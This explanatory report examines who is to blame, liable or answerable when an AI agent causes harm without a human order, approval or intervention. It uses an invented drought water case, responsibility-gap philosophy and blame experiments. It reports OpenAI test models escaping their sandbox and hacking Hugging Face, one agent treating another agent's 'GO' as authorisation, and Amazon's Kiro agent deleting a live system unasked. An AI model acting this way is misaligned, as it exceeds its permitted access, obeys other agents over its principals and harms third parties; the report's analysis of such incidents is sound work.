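# Who answers for harm when an AI system acted without a human order and nobody stopped it

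## The question, the parties and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to pursue a goal. People set the goal and usually some limits. When one of the agent's actions, or a long run of them, injures somebody, the usual way to find out who answers for it is to look for the person who gave the order. With an agent, it may be that nobody ordered or approved the harmful action and nobody stopped the system in time.

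The question of who answers for such harm includes who deserves blame, who has to pay, and who has to explain what happened and put it right. The answers can be different people, even for the same event. They are hardest to find when the harm is large and an automated decision causes it only through the choices of thousands of other people, such as families who decide to move away.

### Three ways for a human to be absent

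"No human was involved" can mean that nobody gave an order, that nobody gave approval, or that nobody intervened.

An AI system acts without a human order when nobody has told it to do the particular thing that causes the harm. Somebody has nearly always told it to do something, though, so much depends on how narrowly one describes the instruction. A manager who tells an agent to cut a hospital's costs has not ordered it to cancel the oxygen contract, but has ordered the work that led to the cancellation.

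If nobody approved an action before the system carried it out, the designers may have left out an approval step, the action may have been too small to require approval, or the system may have bypassed the approval step. In the first two cases, people had decided beforehand that nobody needed to review the action, while in the third the system did something people had tried to prevent.

"No intervention" means that nobody stopped the system once it was running. The relevant facts are who could see what was going on, who had the power to halt it, and for how long. Unlike most orders and approvals, intervention also comes in degrees. A person who halts a system on the ninth day has intervened, but too late to prevent what happened on the first eight.

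A human order, human approval and someone able to stop the system can each be missing without the others. A clerk who clicks "accept" on a machine's proposal has approved something they never ordered. An engineer on the night shift may be able to halt a process that nobody was asked to approve. The hard cases are those in which all three are missing.

### What "responsible" can mean

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tells the story of a sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has in ordinary speech. The captain is in charge of a ship and everyone on it. On his last voyage he gets drunk every night, and the ship is lost. He blames the winter storms. A criminal court convicts him of negligence, and a civil court holds him liable for the lives and property lost. He is also morally to blame for the deaths.

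The captain had role responsibility before anything went wrong, because his post gave him the duty to look after passengers and crew. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought about the loss. It implies no fault, so the storms can have it as well as the captain. To find the captain blameworthy, people have to think that he could have understood and controlled what he was doing, so doctors in Hart's story consider whether he was sane. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment.

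Hart classified the senses of "responsibility" slightly differently, treating moral blame and legal liability as two forms of one sense, and the capacity to understand and control one's conduct as a separate sense. For harm done by AI systems, it helps to keep blame and liability separate, because the law sometimes makes people pay when they did nothing blameworthy. For example, an employer may have to pay for a driver's carelessness, however carefully the firm chose and trained the driver.

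An AI system can cause a loss, as the storm does in the story. It is much more doubtful that it could ever take the captain's place. If no person fits there either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a situation in which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it.

Hart's senses leave out explanation, which is often what victims want first. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Accountability requires all of these parts. A company that publishes a candid report has explained itself, but it has not been accountable in Bovens's sense if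 nobody can question the report or act on it.

Accountability can also exist without liability, and the reverse. A captain who loses a ship in a freak storm through no fault of their own still has to explain the loss to an inquiry. A company can settle a claim under a confidentiality clause, so that the victims are paid but never learn what happened.

### The parties

This report refers to four parties. The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The vendor builds a finished system on that model and sells it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and sets its goals and limits. The overseer is the person who watches the system as it runs and can stop it.

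Each party has some control over the system but lacks some relevant knowledge. The developer shapes the model's general tendencies but often has little idea what a particular buyer will use it for. The vendor knows how the finished product works but may never see where it runs. The deployer knows the place and the people in it but probably couldn't explain why the model selects one plan over another. The overseer can stop everything at once but has to rely on screens and alarms that other people designed. One organisation can fill several of these roles, which makes it harder for it to argue that somebody else had the missing knowledge.

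### The water case

The following example is invented. Call it the water case.

A public water authority faces a drought. It runs an AI system bought from a vendor, who built the system on a developer's model. The authority gives the system the goal of minimising economic loss. The system may adjust deliveries by itself, but any single change of 5 percentage points or more needs a human's approval. An overseer watches the system and can halt it.

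Over ten weeks the system cuts deliveries to a farming district of 30,000 people by 30 percentage points of its old allocation, 3 points a week. Each weekly cut is too small to need approval, and no alarm sounds. Within a year 6,000 people leave, and unrest follows in the town they move to.

| The water case in figures | |
|---|---|
| People who leave the district within a year | 6,000 |
| People who leave in a normal year | 1,500 |
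| Estimated number who would have left in the same drought under the old allocation | 4,000 |
| Lost farm income and land value | 35 million |
| Cost of relocation | 10 million |
| Riot damage | 15 million |
| Total losses | 60 million |

The estimate of 4,000 is a counterfactual, meaning a statement of what would have happened without the decision. The drought would have driven many people out whatever the system did.

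The authority ordered a reduction in economic loss, but nobody ordered cuts to this district. Nobody approved the cuts, because each was too small to need approval. Nobody intervened, because the overseer had no sign that intervention was needed. Yet the cuts total six times the change that the authority wanted a person to decide on. Somebody chose to limit the size of each cut. A limit on the total change over a fortnight would have brought in a person in the second week, because any two consecutive cuts add up to 6 points.

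Hart's distinctions settle part of the case. The authority has role responsibility for the district's water. The system's decisions helped to cause the losses, and so did the drought, like the storms in Hart's example of the captain. Blame and liability have yet to be decided for each of the four parties separately.

Parts of this case already happen in practice. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Securing freshwater for all*, a survey chapter on AI and fresh water, lists AI methods that forecast water demand, map irrigated land from satellite images, and improve predictions of floods and droughts. Researchers and water managers have also used AI to optimise irrigation, reservoirs and dams, and industrial and household water use. Much of this gives information to the people who decide. Optimising a reservoir comes closer to deciding, but none of the chapter's examples reduces a whole district's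 supply, week after week, on its own authority.

That standing permission to act is the invented part of the example. An authority willing to grant it could send the optimiser's output straight to the gates and pumps without any great technical advance.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes two weaknesses that would make the water case worse. Water records in most regions have gaps in both place and time, so a system may be optimising on poor data. Many of the models are also opaque, so even the experts who build them may be unable to explain a particular result. The chapter singles out allocation decisions as an area where this opacity matters. If a farmer asks why the district lost its water, the authority may be unable to give a good answer, even if it wants to.

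### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

No real case closely matches the water case, but one unusually well-documented incident has all the elements of an AI system acting without a human order.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that it ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the most that the models could do. The models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI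 had asked to investigate, counted about 700 agents taking part.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring. On 16 July it disclosed the intrusion publicly and said it had informed law enforcement. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but not whose it was. According to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), many experts assumed that a foreign government was probing defences.

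OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start an investigation and begin stopping the test runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The models had got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so identifying the source took nine days from the break-in and four from Hugging Face's announcement. It also depended on the party at fault coming forward, because Hugging Face could not name a culprit when it published its findings.

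OpenAI's staff had ordered hacking, but against test problems inside a closed environment, and nobody ordered an attack on another company. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human approved them either, but one agent acted on what it took to be approval. It had noted in its written reasoning that the users had not asked for anything to be done to Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took that as authorisation and carried on. Humans did eventually intervene. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its side, and OpenAI stopped its own runs about a week after the worst of the break-in.

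TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that some security researchers put less weight on the machine's autonomy and pointed to human error, saying that people may not have isolated the test environment properly. Both descriptions can be true, since people may have been careless in setting up the test even though nobody ordered the break-in.

OpenAI conceded that the incident "should never have occurred". A team inside the company had seen an agent overstepping its limits as early as late May, but the significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July, and testing resumed. The company had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning but had not run them on this test. OpenAI found that the current version of these tools, if running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models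 got into Hugging Face's systems.

In the August post, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report of the same day, which Forlini quotes, says that they "could have" done so. The difference would matter to lawyers on either side of a court case, because "should" comes close to admitting fault, while "could" admits only that a quicker response was possible.

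To prevent a repetition, OpenAI also withdrew the research model from use, paused part of its training work and tightened its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme that offers its models to cyber defenders.

In Hart's terms, OpenAI accepted causal responsibility in July and, by August, had also accepted that it had failed in its role as the organisation in charge of the test. It was the developer, the deployer and the overseers' employer, with no vendor in between, so there was no one else to blame. In the water case, separate parties hold those roles. Another difference is probably more important. The water system never breaks a limit, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of the limits that people had set for them, a problem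 for which stronger barriers are an obvious remedy.

OpenAI has not accepted legal liability. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. TechSpot reports that instead of suing, Delangue asked for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The request for records, which is a demand for accountability, has been partly met, as METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI limited their inquiry to the events of 7 to 13 July, and they had no power to impose anything on the company.

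Public bodies do have such power, but no law had required anyone to notify them. Bailey points out that the incident would not have triggered a duty to report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. A coalition of 15 states demanded explanations afterwards, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress responded with bills.

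Outsiders brought the lawsuits. On 29 September, a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The group says the hack forced it to divert staff and money. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and seeks no damages, and that Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

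LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four other AI companies on 12 November, also seeking a court order, in this case to halt the development of new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in. It alleges that AI agents acted without human control in other episodes too, including one in which an agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and another in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

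California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the public at large, and asks the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, and one of "80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. None of the three suits, as reported, seeks compensation for Hugging Face.

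## Whether anyone is morally to blame

To blame someone is to hold what they did against them, by resenting it or by thinking they deserve criticism or punishment for it. Philosophers usually require that the person had control over what they did, and that they knew what they were doing or could have found out. Most people would excuse a driver who lost control because his brakes failed without warning, or a nurse who unknowingly injected the wrong drug because a factory had mislabelled the bottle. They would reconsider excusing the driver if he had skipped his last three services.

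In the water case, nobody chose the cuts to the farming district, and the authority's staff may not have noticed them at the time. If nobody controlled the cuts or knew about them, perhaps nobody is to blame.

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave this possibility its name. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the operating manual settles who is responsible. It tells operators what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control over the machine and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside the manual, as when a candle explodes, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. Matthias thinks that machines which learn upset this arrangement, and he gives five premises:

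1. Programmers once wrote every instruction and could check each one. The designers of a neural network only set up its training, and cannot read off what it has learned.
2. The machine goes on learning in use, so its surroundings shape its behaviour as well as its makers.
3. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable however good the design.
4. People often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast, has better information than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
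5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control or medical diagnosis.

Matthias concludes that nobody controls a growing class of machine actions well enough to take responsibility for them. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

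The premise about designers losing sight of what their systems have learned has held up well. Learning in use matters less than Matthias supposed, since a fixed program with the same goal and limits could have made the same cuts in the water case. His premise about supervision combines two different situations. People can't supervise a machine that is too fast for them to follow, but an organisation that finds supervision too expensive has chosen not to supervise, and others can ask whether that was a good choice. Speed is no excuse in the water case, because the cuts took ten weeks and one line in a weekly report would have shown the running total. We may also need capable machines without needing them to act alone. The authority could have used the same system to advise a person who set the deliveries.

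Much then depends on what a person has to foresee. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best does not let anyone predict what a given lift will do. But people often blame each other on the basis of statistical knowledge. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit a pedestrian, but few people think this excuses him. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but his critics consider it the main one.

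### Sparrow's killer robots

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by an AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

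Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be put on trial when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, in which case the army took over the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land off target. But a shell does not pick its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Holding the machine responsible would require that people could punish it, and so that it could suffer in a way that might move them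 to pity. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet that standard.

Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but understand too little to bear the blame themselves. He goes further than Matthias, concluding that it is unethical to use a type of weapon in war if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that an army owes its enemies enough respect that somebody must be responsible for each death, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who it was and why.

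The weak point in Sparrow's argument is his assumption that when one agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. People do not judge each other this way. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a furious friend shares the blame for the shooting, even though the friend pulled the trigger freely. The comparison with child soldiers also weakens his argument, because most people would blame the commander who sent children into battle. Sparrow could correctly reply that being to blame for using children is different from being to blame for a particular killing that a child decides on. The two sides really disagree about whether blame for creating a danger is enough when the danger turns into a disaster.

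### Blame for putting the system to work

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander may be unable to pick the weapon's target but can decide whether to deploy it. Himmelreich takes this as a step towards the more general view that people can be responsible for harm because they are in command. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

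*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in an online service, deleted the live system and rebuilt it without asking anyone. This caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed it to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The paper agrees that people's earlier choices lie behind every such "decision" by a machine. But it objects to blaming the engineer, who had no means of interrupting the agent, while the company had a rule that two people must approve changes and had never extended it to AI agents. Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap can therefore be right that an earlier human choice was at fault, but an organisation can still blame the person closest to the incident for it.

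Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when they arise, though he does not deny that they could. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame because she was careless, even though she could not predict or control what the vehicle did. The same goes for anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously, so a gap can arise only where everybody took proper care. Königs wants to know what sort of conduct would be blameless when an autonomous system does the damage, but blameworthy if an ordinary machine had done it. He thinks nobody has given a clear answer.

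The best answer for defenders of the gap is that people may have made every earlier choice well by the standards available at the time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge. Part of the dispute is whether anyone can set a comparable standard for AI. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would reply that a harm that happens despite proper care is an accident. But such a harm does not always feel like one. Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Königs quotes, requires that a human who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. The water case meets that condition, because a manager who cut a district's water by 3 points a week for ten weeks, always staying below the 5 points that needed approval, would look like someone dodging the rule. The system may not have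 intended to dodge it, but the farmers are in the same position as if it had.

As the facts stand, however, there is no gap in responsibility, because the authority did not take enough care. It limited each change but not the total, although anyone who has set a spending limit for staff knows that people can split a large purchase into small ones. The authority is to blame for that omission, but it is less clear whether it is also to blame for the unrest a year later, because the drought and many other people's choices came in between.

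A true responsibility gap would require a more careful authority that had capped the running total, tested the system on records of past droughts, and still encountered a harmful pattern that no test had suggested. Such cases probably occur, but they should become rarer for any given kind of failure, because each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. OpenAI had already seen an agent overstep its limits in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and other developers can now read about both.

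Unlike critics who trace blame back to an earlier choice, Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology, so technology creates no gap in the first place. This will not persuade anyone who, like Matthias, starts from strict conditions of control and knowledge. New facts about AI will not settle the debate if, as Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, much of it repeats older disputes about what responsibility is, including how much weight to give to reactions such as resentment.

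### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say there is a culpability gap when nobody is to blame for a harm, and they describe three other gaps. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and has no reasons to give the patient. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. This can happen because programmers and data analysts now make decisions that officials used to make, often in private firms whose work nobody outside can inspect. An active responsibility gap exists when those who design or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

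The water case shows the public accountability gap most clearly, since the authority may be unable to give the farmers a reason they can understand. The overseer would probably have as much trouble explaining the cuts to a colleague, which is the moral accountability gap. The case also shows signs of an active responsibility gap, since nobody seems to have thought it was their job to watch the running total. It is doubtful whether there is a culpability gap, the kind that has received the most attention.

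The farmers want to know why the system chose their district, and they might not find out even if somebody took the blame. The head of the authority could accept all the blame on the first day and resign without explaining the choice.

### Many hands

Large organisations caused harms with no obvious culprit long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, named this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s after failings by programmers, engineers, managers and others.

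The problem of many hands and a responsibility gap can look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody steps forward when victims ask who did it. In a true gap, nobody did anything wrong. With many hands, several people usually did, but each did only a little, and outsiders cannot easily find out who did what. An investigation with access to the records can do a great deal to resolve a case of many hands, but it can only confirm a true gap. Königs leaves many hands out of his discussion because the problem also arises where no autonomous system is in use. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues for splitting the concept of a gap in two, with one half reserved for "epistemic" gaps, which concern knowledge.

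AI agents add to the number of contributors behind an action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists what may go into a single action: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own generated text, and input from other agents and tools. The Hugging Face break-in involved roughly 700 agents, and it took outside investigators and about 1,300 transcripts to work out who or what had prompted which step.

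Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that each person's share of responsibility need not shrink as the number of contributors grows. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is something to cut up "like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither is less guilty because the other also fired. Each person's degree of responsibility is harder to determine when the harm needed all the contributions together, as is normal with AI. Kiener accepts that degrees of blame may then vary, but thinks that everyone who contributed still owes the victims an answer. In the water case, both the authority and the vendor would owe one, provided the vendor had some duty to guard against this kind of harm.

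### Blaming the organisation

Another response to the problem of many hands is to blame the organisation. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to form a judgment about that choice from the evidence, and have control over what it does. A well-organised company or public body can meet these conditions.

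The argument against simply adding up the members' responsibility comes from how groups vote. A committee might have to decide whether an AI system may act without approval. The members agree that the system may do so only if its forecasts are reliable and its limits are tight enough.

| | Forecasts reliable? | Limits tight enough? | Let it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
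| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it lets the system act alone, although two of its three members think the system should not. Each member may have weighed the evidence conscientiously. The decision belongs to the committee and its procedure, and if it was a bad one, List and Pettit would say the committee can be at fault even if no member is.

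OpenAI missed warning signs before July. The team that saw them and the leaders who could have acted on them were different people. Perhaps no individual knew enough to deserve much blame, but the company as a whole had the information, and it was the company's job to bring it together.

The usual objection to blaming an organisation is that it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow. It feels no guilt, and any penalty falls on its staff, its shareholders or, for a water authority, the public, including the farmers who lost their water. Blaming the organisation can also shelter the managers who designed its bad procedures. List and Pettit can fairly reply that blame is a way to demand change as well as to cause pain, and that an organisation can change its rules, but this works only if somebody then asks who wrote the old rules.

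List has since compared organisations with AI systems, and suggests that AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents themselves. Matthias's 2004 paper traced the difficulty to the machines, but by 2023 he was at least as worried about the power of the people who sell them. He told The Irish Times that year that the gap will not close until somebody takes on the big technology firms, including Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

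### Wanting someone to punish

Even if nobody deserves blame, victims may badly want somebody to suffer for what happened. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for this mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the absence of a fitting target. People may then find a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that cannot give them what they want.

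A retribution gap can exist even when someone is to blame in a milder way. Königs notes that Danaher, unlike most writers on the subject, does not think carelessness is enough to deserve retribution. On that view, the water authority could be at fault for drawing its limits badly, and the farmers could still have nobody whom it would be right to punish severely.

The wish to punish someone for harm an AI system caused may not matter morally. People also want someone to punish after floods and epidemics, and the wish is no evidence that anyone deserves it. Perhaps the sensible response is to help people let go of it. That is harder to recommend when an authority's own system made the decision than after a flood, and the authority would benefit if people did let go.

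*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and whoever chooses carries heavy guilt. Handing such choices to a machine can relieve people of that guilt. Sharing out water in a drought is a fair example, because somebody will go short whatever the official decides.

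But deciding who goes short, and defending that decision in public, is a large part of the official's job. If a machine takes over, the official may feel better, but the farmers lose the person they could argue with. Danaher's argument is more convincing for private burdens, such as a doctor's choice between two patients with equal claims, than for public ones.

Königs also thinks that gaps, if they exist, need not worry anyone much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something has gone wrong. They disagree here mostly about what "responsibility gap" means, since Königs had already written that if a gap is problematic by definition, his claim becomes that there are no gaps.

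### Taking responsibility

One could ask somebody to become responsible instead of looking for a person who already is. In answer to Sparrow, Champagne and Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do.

Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. An innocent man who volunteers to go to prison in his brother's place is still innocent. Kiener (2022) therefore proposes only that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused by declaring that they are, roughly as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. They can do this before or after the harm. An answerable person owes the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology, but does not have to accept punishment.

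OpenAI did something close to this in July, when it identified its own models as the source of the break-in and began to explain, while accepting no legal liability. The example also shows the problem with relying on volunteers, since a company decides for itself when to take responsibility, how much to take and what to leave out. It could also pay a junior employee to answer for the harm. And if nobody volunteers, the victims have no grounds for complaint under this theory.

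Kiener's later work on the "abundance" of responsibility partly meets that worry, because it makes answering compulsory. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck, having done nothing wrong. People would still be appalled if the driver shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes an answer for it, whether or not they were at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Kiener seems right about what the parents can reasonably ask for. However, his view doesn't close the gap in blame, and it creates a practical problem that he acknowledges. If hundreds of people worked on a system, the victims can demand answers from all of them,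 and each can hope that somebody else will answer first.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would say. Carro and Lagnado (2026) collected people's judgments in five online experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States read short stories in which hacking emptied accounts at a fictional bank. In the basic version, a user asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to break into hundreds of accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how far each could have foreseen the outcome.

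The first experiment had 50 participants, who rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second had 159 participants, each of whom read one of three versions that differed in how much the AI decided for itself. In the third, which had 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings for blame. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by how much that difference varied between participants. By convention, 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

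| What happens in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking (first experiment) | 45 | 78 | 0.66 |
| User orders hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking (second experiment) | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI orders hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
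| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. When the human and the AI both knowingly took part, participants blamed the human more, regardless of which one gave the order. Whether the AI chose only the means or also the goal made no significant difference.

The fourth experiment, with 160 participants, added the developer, who had either found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or had not run the tests. In both versions, participants saw the developer as a major cause, about equal to the user when the user ordered the crime and to the AI when the AI chose it. They rated the user as less of a cause when the story included the developer, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

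In the last experiment, also with 160 recruits, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Where the AI chose the hacking, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing as before.

Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still treat humans as causes even when an AI chose the means. That is true of how people judge, but Matthias and Sparrow were asking whether such judgments are fair, which no survey can settle. Some of the findings even suggest that people's blame is a poor guide to desert. A user does not become less guilty because the software is represented as two components instead of one. Ratings above 70 for the AI also mean that participants directed a good deal of blame at something that, on Sparrow's account, cannot deserve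 any, which is close to the mismatch Danaher described.

The experiments are more useful for predicting whom people will blame. Judges and juries rely partly on common sense about causes, and politicians respond to public anger, so a developer that skips its safety tests should expect people to see it as a cause even when the AI chose the crime. A vendor might notice that describing its product as several components takes blame off the customer. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the water case. The stories all involve an obvious crime, while the water system broke no rule, and none of them includes an organisation that set the limits or an overseer who could have stopped the AI.

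## When failing to stop a system makes a person responsible

In the water case, many people would first blame the overseer, because they could have halted the system and did not. Lawyers and philosophers call a failure to act an omission. Everyone fails to do countless things at every moment, and almost all of these omissions are blameless, so deciding which ones make a person responsible takes some care.

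People are usually responsible for a harm they failed to prevent if they had a duty to act, knew or had reason to know that they should, could have acted in time, and would have made a difference by acting. If any of these is missing, they have an excuse. A lifeguard has a duty to save a drowning swimmer but is not to blame if she was already rescuing someone else, or if the swimmer was dead before anyone could have reached him.

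English and American law impose no general duty to rescue strangers, so lawyers look for a special reason why a particular person had to act. One reason is the person's job. In 1902 an English court convicted Philip Pittwood, who kept the gate at a level crossing, of manslaughter. He had gone to lunch and left the gate open, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. Another reason is that the person created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about a fire he had started. In the water case, the overseer has a duty that comes from the job, like Pittwood's. The authority also has a duty like Miller's, because it set the system running.

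### The overseer in the water case

The overseer had a duty to watch the system and the power to halt it. There was plenty of time to do so, since the cuts to deliveries took ten weeks. Halting the system after five weeks would have prevented half of the cuts.

The case against the overseer fails because the overseer did not know about the pattern of cuts and had no reason to know. "Reason to know" covers whatever a careful person in the same post would have found out. No alarm sounded and no single cut looked unusual, so a careful overseer with the same screens would probably have missed the pattern too. The answer would change if farmers had been calling the control room since the fourth week, or if the overseer had muted the alarms, but neither happened.

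An overseer may not have time to check every decision a system makes. Suppose the system controls 400 gates and makes one decision an hour for each. That comes to 3,200 decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves nine seconds per decision if the overseer never takes a break. Spending 30 seconds on each would take about 27 hours.

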